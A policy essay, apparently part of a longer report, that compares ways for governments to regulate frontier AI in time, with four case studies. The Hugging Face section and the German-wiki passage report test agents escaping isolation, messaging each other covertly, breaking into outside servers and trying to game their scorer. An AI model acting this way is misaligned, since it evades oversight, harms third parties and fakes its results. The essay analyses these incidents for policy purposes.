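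Courts usually act last. Thomson Reuters sued Ross in May 2020 for copying its legal summaries, and the judge ruled on fair use only in February 2025. Ross had stopped operating four years earlier, partly because of the cost of the lawsuit. Other rules on training data can be faster. California passed its disclosure law in 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. But developers still do not know for certain what they may copy, and the models they trained in the meantime are already on the market.

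### Can governments write faster rules?

A legislature can save time by letting officials update the details of a law. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission change the compute threshold for general-purpose models unless the Parliament or the member states object within three months, or six if they ask for more time. This is far quicker than passing a new law and would help keep thresholds from becoming outdated, but only if officials use the power. The US Treasury could have raised its $10,000 threshold for bank reports, but left it unchanged for more than fifty years after 1972. Inflation cut the threshold's real value by more than 80 percent, so banks had to report many more ordinary payments. Officials may also change a threshold under pressure from the companies it affects, with less public attention than a vote would attract.

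An expiry date forces the legislature to look at a law again. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protected companies from lawsuits when they shared information about attacks, was due to expire after ten years. It had wide support, but Congress let it lapse on 30 September 2025 amid a dispute over the federal budget. Companies went without the protection for six weeks before Congress temporarily restored it. An AI safety law with an expiry date could likewise lapse at a bad moment for reasons unrelated to AI. Legislators could reduce this risk by keeping the law in force until they vote to change or repeal it, but that would remove much of the pressure to act.

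Emergency orders are regulators' fastest tool. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI restored service four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered, while more people used tools that disguise their location to get around the block.

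Temporary orders also tend to last. In February 2018 the US Drug Enforcement Administration banned all chemical relatives of fentanyl for two years without first testing whether each one was dangerous. Congress extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2025, though some scientists complained that it hindered their research.

Hadfield suggests a way to make an emergency order harder to evade. Frontier developers would register each model with the government and disclose in confidence how they trained and tested it. Businesses would have to check that a model was registered before they used it, much as employers check that a new worker has permission to work. If one developer reported a dangerous ability that others had missed, the government could suspend the registration of similar models, and businesses would have to stop using them. A suspension would not stop criminals from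 using a model, and it would apply to the developer's own use only if the law covered that.

### Private standards and private regulators

Many governments leave the technical details to private bodies. Marchant favours this kind of "soft law", which includes voluntary codes and industry standards. His paper *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* adapts Churchill's remark about democracy, suggesting that soft law may be the worst form of governance except for all the others. A standards body can update a document without a vote in parliament. But private bodies are not always faster. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards organisations to write the standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed the deadline, which was a main reason for the EU's delay.

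Hadfield sees two reasons why this arrangement works badly for AI. Private groups end up deciding how much risk the public should accept, and nobody yet has the science to write good tests. With Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, she proposes a market of licensed private regulators:

1. The government sets a result that AI companies must achieve. For example, a hiring tool must not discriminate in a way that would lose in court.
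2. It licenses several private regulators, each of which works out its own tests and technical rules for achieving that result.
3. Every company covered by the law must hire one of them and follow its rules.
4. The government checks the results, and suspends or withdraws the licence of a regulator whose methods fail.

The regulators would compete for customers, so they would have a reason to invest in better and cheaper ways of testing. Officials would need to know only whether the tests had worked, not how to test a model themselves.

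*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes making the arrangement voluntary. A developer that met a private regulator's standards would be protected from lawsuits over what its customers did with its models. This would give companies a reason to join without waiting for a mandatory regime, but victims would bear the losses from a bad standard.

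American stockbrokers already have a private regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which can fine them or expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA and must approve its rules. FINRA shows that a private body can enforce rules on a whole industry, but it has no competitors, and Hadfield notes that some scholars think it has become too much like a government agency. Federally recognized credit rating agencies did compete, but their paying customers were the issuers whose securities they rated. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they gave top ratings to mortgage investments that later collapsed.

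Hadfield thinks private regulators are probably no more likely to be captured than public ones, because a corrupt private regulator would lose its licence and all its income. That threat is believable only if the regulator's customers can move to another one. There are so few companies at the frontier that there may be too little business for several regulators, and a government might hesitate to close one that supervised half the industry. Private regulation seems better suited to hiring tools, where there are many more customers and somebody can measure the result. Officials would have no results to check for a catastrophe that has never happened.

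### Duties that grow with the model

A law can also set out in advance what a developer must do when its models reach certain abilities, so that nobody has to write a new rule each time. Some developers have made promises of this kind. Anthropic, for example, has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. As Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company plans, by then, to have made its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development.

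In August 2026 Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached the line. METR's estimate of a doubled pace puts the company almost exactly on it. If AI caused 80 percent of the extra progress, as METR thinks, AI alone would have raised the pace to about:

1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 times

This is just below the line, but METR's range of 1.3 to 3 extends well to either side. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks Anthropic appears to have crossed the line already.

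The example shows how such duties can fail even when everyone is honest. The company decides whether it has reached its own line, the measurement is too rough to tell, and Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence from the public report. A legislature could reduce the problem by having an outside body decide and by requiring the safeguards as soon as the line fell within the range of a reasonable estimate. Some developers would then pay for protection earlier than necessary, but the expense would be modest if the alternative was to learn only after a theft that they had reached the line.

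### Slowing the developers down

The other way to narrow the gap is to slow AI. Developers did this several times in 2026, mostly after their own systems had misbehaved. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped its outside cyberattack tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI paused most other work that let its most capable models use tools. Press Trust of India linked this pause to an agent that had got around limits on its internet access, while AP linked it to agents that had probed government websites. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the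 model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests.

These pauses gave the companies time to fix particular faults, but they gave lawmakers hardly any extra time. If all progress stopped for two weeks in a year, the eightfold rise would become about 7.4-fold. To limit the rise to a doubling while legislators spent a year on a rule, developers would have to slow to a third of their present speed, so that each doubling took twelve months instead of four.

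Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for something more lasting on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, agreement within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same and agreed on the need to set a pace. Elon Musk also endorsed the essay. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though his company had delayed a model over safety concerns. President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

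The usual objection to slowing down is that a company or country that does so alone will be overtaken by a less careful one. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it weakened its promise to pause. An agreement to slow down together would avoid this problem, but competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law. Ball points out that even sharing safety research carries this risk, unless the government or a private regulator acts as go-between. An American agreement would also not bind Chinese developers, who have been only months behind on many tests.

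Other critics think a pause could make later progress more sudden. If companies kept buying chips while they held back training, they could train a much larger model as soon as the pause ended. A slowdown also delays benefits, such as new medicines, and may help the leading companies if it keeps newer ones from catching up. These drawbacks are easier to justify if governments use the time well, and the extra 16 months in the EU will show whether the EU can do so.

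Somebody would also have to check that companies were keeping to the agreed pace. The closest thing to a trial of such checks is METR's study of Anthropic, which began a month before Amodei's essay. METR had access to unpublished models, training data and staff, and could estimate the company's speed, which no outsider had been able to do before. But it could not publish most of its evidence, and its estimate was so wide that a company that doubled its pace and one that raised it by less than a third would both fit within it.

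Scientists have paused a powerful technology before. In July 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms, and most did. Researchers met at Asilomar in California the following February to agree on precautions, and the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in June 1976. The pause gave governments enough time to write rules because they paid for most of the research and could refuse funding to anyone who ignored the rules. Frontier AI developers depend instead on investors who expect a return from the next model, and Anthropic began selling its shares to the public in the autumn of 2026.

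## Which lever reaches which risk?

Even a rule adopted in time may apply to someone who cannot prevent the harm. Four cases show which risks each lever can reach: a break-in by AI agents during a test, a downloadable model that could help make a biological weapon, a biased hiring tool, and a foreign developer that rents chips in a third country. In each case it matters who could have known about the danger, who could have acted before the harm, and how much the rule would have burdened others.

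### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. Each AI agent worked on its own task in an isolated virtual computer, and most were supposed to have no access to the internet or to one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account of what happened:

- **Late May:** An internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet during training.
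- **5 July:** After an outage, the security team repaired the shared system that the agents had misused. The managers in charge did not know about the messages, and the tests resumed.
- **8 July:** Agents in the new tests found another way to exchange messages.
- **11 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face's servers.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the attack. It had stopped the intrusion itself, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED.
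- **19 to 21 July:** A security alert led OpenAI to its own agents. It began stopping the tests, told Hugging Face and made its role public.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, then investigated. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack. Many agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scoring program worked, so they could make a cheated answer look honest. OpenAI's version of the program did not check for cheating, so the attack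 could not have improved their scores.

OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the attack. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI launched that month, also took part, but they too were running in the internal test and not for a customer.

Only OpenAI could have known about the attack beforehand. It already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. The company says the version it was using in August would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, though it may have improved the software since July. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI on 16 November, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026), but no court has ruled yet. OpenAI told CBS News that the suit singles it out for a problem every major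 laboratory has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

The outside investigators cannot settle this dispute. They spent six days at OpenAI, looked only at events between 26 June and 13 July, and agreed not to examine how the company responded. METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models themselves, read complete records and interview staff, according to the news site The Decoder.

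A duty to isolate such tests, monitor them and stop them after a serious alarm would have applied to the one company that could have prevented the harm. It would also place little burden on others, because so few companies run tests like these. OpenAI has since told its staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Six months before the attack, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argued that auditors should examine a developer's internal use of AI as well as its products. An auditor who read OpenAI's records in June might have asked why agents had been online in May.

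Existing law did much less. California's emergency office decided that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain that only the law's clause on deception could apply, and that a materially higher risk of catastrophe would be hard to prove in this case. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes the earlier bill would have covered the attack. But SB 1047 also counted only incidents that demonstrably raised the risk of a catastrophe, so the same argument could have arisen.

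In Europe, the scope of the duty to report AI incidents is disputed. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the break-in, which the company did, but may not cover later incidents of this kind. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the reporting duty begins only when a model is on the market.

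The break-in was one of several such incidents in 2026. OpenAI's agents also took over a disused German wiki for two months and left about 18,000 posts there, mostly to pass messages to one another. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI told California that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, though IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) stresses that these are the company's own reports and not 80 confirmed attacks. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each incident once, the penalty would be:

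80 × $2,500 = $200,000 per defendant

A court might count far more violations than that, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the fine.

The other levers could have done little. A report on OpenAI's chips would have shown only that it had many. No sector regulator supervises internal tests, and filtering hacking out of the training data would have weakened defenders too. OpenAI did find that one of its training runs had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating. Representative Ro Khanna wants a federal institute to regulate that kind of training, but this would regulate the developer's methods rather than its data.

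### An open-weight model that could help make a biological weapon

Suppose a developer has trained a model that could guide someone with little scientific training through much of the work of making a biological weapon, and plans to publish the weights. If the developer tests the model properly, it can discover the danger and then delay publication, train a safer version, or keep the model on its own machines.

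Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses most of this control and can no longer watch for misuse or withdraw the model. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model privately, ignore later corrections and cheaply retrain it to stop refusing requests. A platform such as Hugging Face can remove the original files but not the downloaded copies.

There may be little time between the first hosted model with a dangerous ability and the first open one. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. In October 2025 it used its combined index to estimate an average gap of about three months. Because the methods differ, the gap may have shrunk less than these figures suggest. The second estimate is also more than a year old.

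Anthropic tightened its safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could no longer rule out that the model would substantially help someone with basic technical training make such a weapon. Epoch's estimates put the arrival of an open model of similar general ability between August 2025 and March 2027. But general ability is only a rough guide to skill in biology, and the open model's developer may have filtered out the relevant knowledge. OpenAI expects that open models will soon match the hacking ability of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

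A duty to test models before publication is therefore the best use of the developer lever, but it works only on developers the government can reach. Wiener told Mission Local that countless open models are already available and many come from overseas. A compute threshold can help officials identify large models to ask about, but it may miss a small biological model. Restrictions on data can help as long as the most dangerous measurements remain unpublished.

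After publication, the most useful control may lie outside AI. Someone who wants to build a virus will often need to order DNA, and the companies that make it can check orders against known dangerous sequences. This screening needs updating as AI improves. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann and colleagues, several of them at Microsoft, reported that AI-redesigned versions of toxic proteins got past some screening programs. After an update, the programs caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work.

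Banning open-weight models altogether would burden legitimate users much more than testing the models before publication would. A hospital may want to run a model on its own machines so that patients' records never leave the building, and researchers need the weights to study how models work. Testing preserves most of these benefits, unless it finds a danger that the developer cannot remove.

### A biased hiring tool built on a bought-in model

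In the third case, a software vendor pays for access to a general-purpose model, adapts it to rank job applicants and sells the tool to employers. The model's developer may know of some biases in the model but does not see the vendor's instructions or the employers' decisions. The vendor can test the tool before selling it, and each employer can compare the men and women it rejects, so both can discover bias and act on it.

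Rules on hiring therefore reach this harm best. Curl and Rozenshtein note that Illinois has a law against discriminatory AI in hiring and that California has issued similar regulations. But New York City's rule shows how little such rules may achieve. Since 2023, the city has required employers to get a yearly independent bias audit of certain hiring tools and publish the results. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits posted by only 18. The other 373 had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers only tools that play a large part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do.

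Courts may also hold the vendor responsible. In 2024 a federal judge let Derek Mobley, a rejected job applicant, sue the software company Workday on the theory that it had acted as an agent of the employers using its tools. The ruling meant that vendors, and not only their customers, might be held liable for discrimination, though it did not find that Workday's tools were biased.

Curl and Rozenshtein warn that limits on AI hiring tools may send employers back to human recruiters, who are also biased. If a tool selects women at 75 percent of the rate for men, and the recruiters it replaced selected them at 65 percent, a ban would make things worse for women. A regulator should therefore compare the tool with the recruiters before banning it, and require the vendor to correct the remaining bias.

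Restricting chips would not prevent discrimination, because a small model can discriminate as easily as a large one. Even with better training data, someone would still need to check the results.

### A foreign developer that rents chips in a third country

Suppose a Chinese developer rents chips in Malaysia to train a model that American officials consider dangerous. The developer has no duty to tell the American government, and its data may come from anywhere. The data centre's operator is the outsider most likely to know about the training, because it can see who is paying and how much computing power they use. It can also act before any harm occurs by refusing the customer.

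The United States can reach the operator through its supply of chips. The interim rule of November 2026 does so once Chinese customers can use more than about 760 H200 chips. But the rule adds data centres together only if they are linked, so a developer might be able to rent 700 chips from each of ten unrelated operators without any of them seeing the whole project. Training across distant sites is slower and harder, though perhaps not by enough to rule this out.

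Rules for developers have much less effect abroad. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek how it used Italians' data. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. Anyone in Italy could still download DeepSeek's published models. Blocking a service can protect people at home from a harmful product, but it does not stop the developer from training a model or supplying it elsewhere.

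In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes letting countries import the most advanced chips only if an international agency has certified their rules for frontier developers, much as nuclear agreements link access to technology to inspections. Belfield points out that each of the controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Today's export controls give Malaysia no reason to supervise the Chinese developer itself, but this plan would.

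The plan would need many governments to agree, and Belfield expects this to take years or even decades. He accepts that the plan would be much less attractive if better algorithms reduced the need for chips or developers learned to train across scattered sites. In the meantime, licences delay harmless customers in Malaysia too, and may lead some of them to buy Chinese chips instead.

### The four cases compared

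The ratings below are judgments about these four cases, not measurements.

| Case | Chips and data centres | Developer | Use | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in during a test | Weak: chip records do not show what agents are doing | Strong: only the developer could see and stop the test | Weak: no deployer or customer was involved | Weak: defenders need the same knowledge of hacking |
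| Open-weight model and a biological weapon | Partial: a threshold finds large models, but copies run on few chips | Strong before publication, weak afterwards | Partial: DNA companies can screen orders | Partial: restrictions help while key data is rare and unpublished |
| Biased hiring tool | None: small models can discriminate too | Partial: the developer can disclose known biases but cannot see the hiring | Strong: the vendor and employer can measure the result | Partial: better examples reduce bias but may not remove it |
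| Foreign developer with rented chips | Fairly strong: the data centre can refuse the customer | Weak, unless the developer needs customers in the regulating country | Partial: a government can block the service at home | Weak: the developer can get data elsewhere |

In surveys, experts also favour rules for developers, though surveys measure opinions, not results. In 2024 Risto Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts about 27 ways to reduce the risks of general-purpose AI. Three did best across all four of the survey's areas of risk, which included weapons of mass destruction and discrimination. They were reporting incidents and sharing security information, outside audits before release, and risk assessments before release. More than 60 percent of the experts rated each favourably. The sample is small for so many specialisms, and the experts answered before the incidents of 2026. Audits and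 assessments tied to a release would have come too late for the break-in at Hugging Face.

Jonas Schuett and colleagues found even stronger agreement in an earlier survey, from 2023. They invited 92 experts, and 51 answered. Of those, 98 percent thought that leading developers should assess risks before release, test for dangerous abilities and allow outside audits. But some of the experts worked for those developers, and the questions covered only what developers should do, so the results cannot show whether controls on chips or uses would work better.

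### How the levers can work together

A government does not have to choose a single row or column of the table. It could combine the levers in four steps:

1. **Compute identifies the developer.** Cloud companies and owners of large clusters report any customer or project close to the compute threshold.
2. **The developer bears the main duties.** It isolates and monitors its tests, reports incidents, and checks for dangerous abilities before it publishes any weights.
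3. **The cloud provider helps to enforce them.** If a developer refuses to comply, the regulator can order the provider to stop supplying computing power.
4. **Sector rules cover what remains.** Employers check their hiring tools, hospitals check their medical ones, and DNA companies screen orders.

Each step makes up for a weakness in another. Officials cannot tell from chip records whether a test is safe, but they can tell whom to ask. A developer abroad can ignore a regulator's letter more easily than the loss of its chips. A vendor whose small model is far below the threshold still has to obey hiring law.

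The third step needs care, because a large developer may use the same data centres to train new models and to serve its customers. Cutting off the developer entirely would stop a dangerous test within hours, but it could also switch off tools that hospitals and businesses rely on. The regulator should be able to suspend one project at a time, which is possible only if the provider can tell the projects apart.

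### How combinations fail

With more rules, several authorities may ask for the same information. From January 2027, a developer that suffers a serious incident may have to report it to three states and the European Commission, under different deadlines. The states and the Commission define an incident differently, and the staff who write the reports may also be the ones trying to contain the incident. Arnold and Llerena suggest a short notice at first and a full report once the emergency is over. A form that every authority accepted would also help.

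Shared duties can also make everyone less careful. Suppose the vendor of a hiring tool finds 80 percent of its faults, and the employer finds 80 percent of the rest. Together they miss 4 percent. If the employer assumes that the vendor has done the work and finds only 20 percent of the rest, they miss 16 percent. Something similar happened inside OpenAI, where one team had seen the agents' messages in May and another repaired the system in July without knowing what the messages meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. Such warnings would probably be passed on even less reliably between separate companies. For each kind of warning, the law should therefore name one party that has to act on it, even if several have to look for it.

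The most serious failure is a blind spot that all the rules share. If four independent checks each miss 10 percent of dangerous models, all four together miss:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

If all four miss the same models, together they still miss 1 in 10. This could happen if every rule used the same compute threshold, which would miss a small but dangerous model, or if every rule began when a product goes on sale, which would miss an internal test. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts in Europe are asking whether the EU Act should cover models still in testing. The Act's research exemption does not cover real-world tests, but it is unclear how the exemption applies to a model that escapes into the real world by itself.

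Incident reports can also miss problems, because a developer can report only what it has noticed. OpenAI's monitoring missed the messages on the German wiki, which outside researchers found. A regulator could pay researchers to look for such traces and reward companies like Hugging Face for reporting attacks that seem to come from AI agents. Both would give officials evidence that does not depend on the developer.
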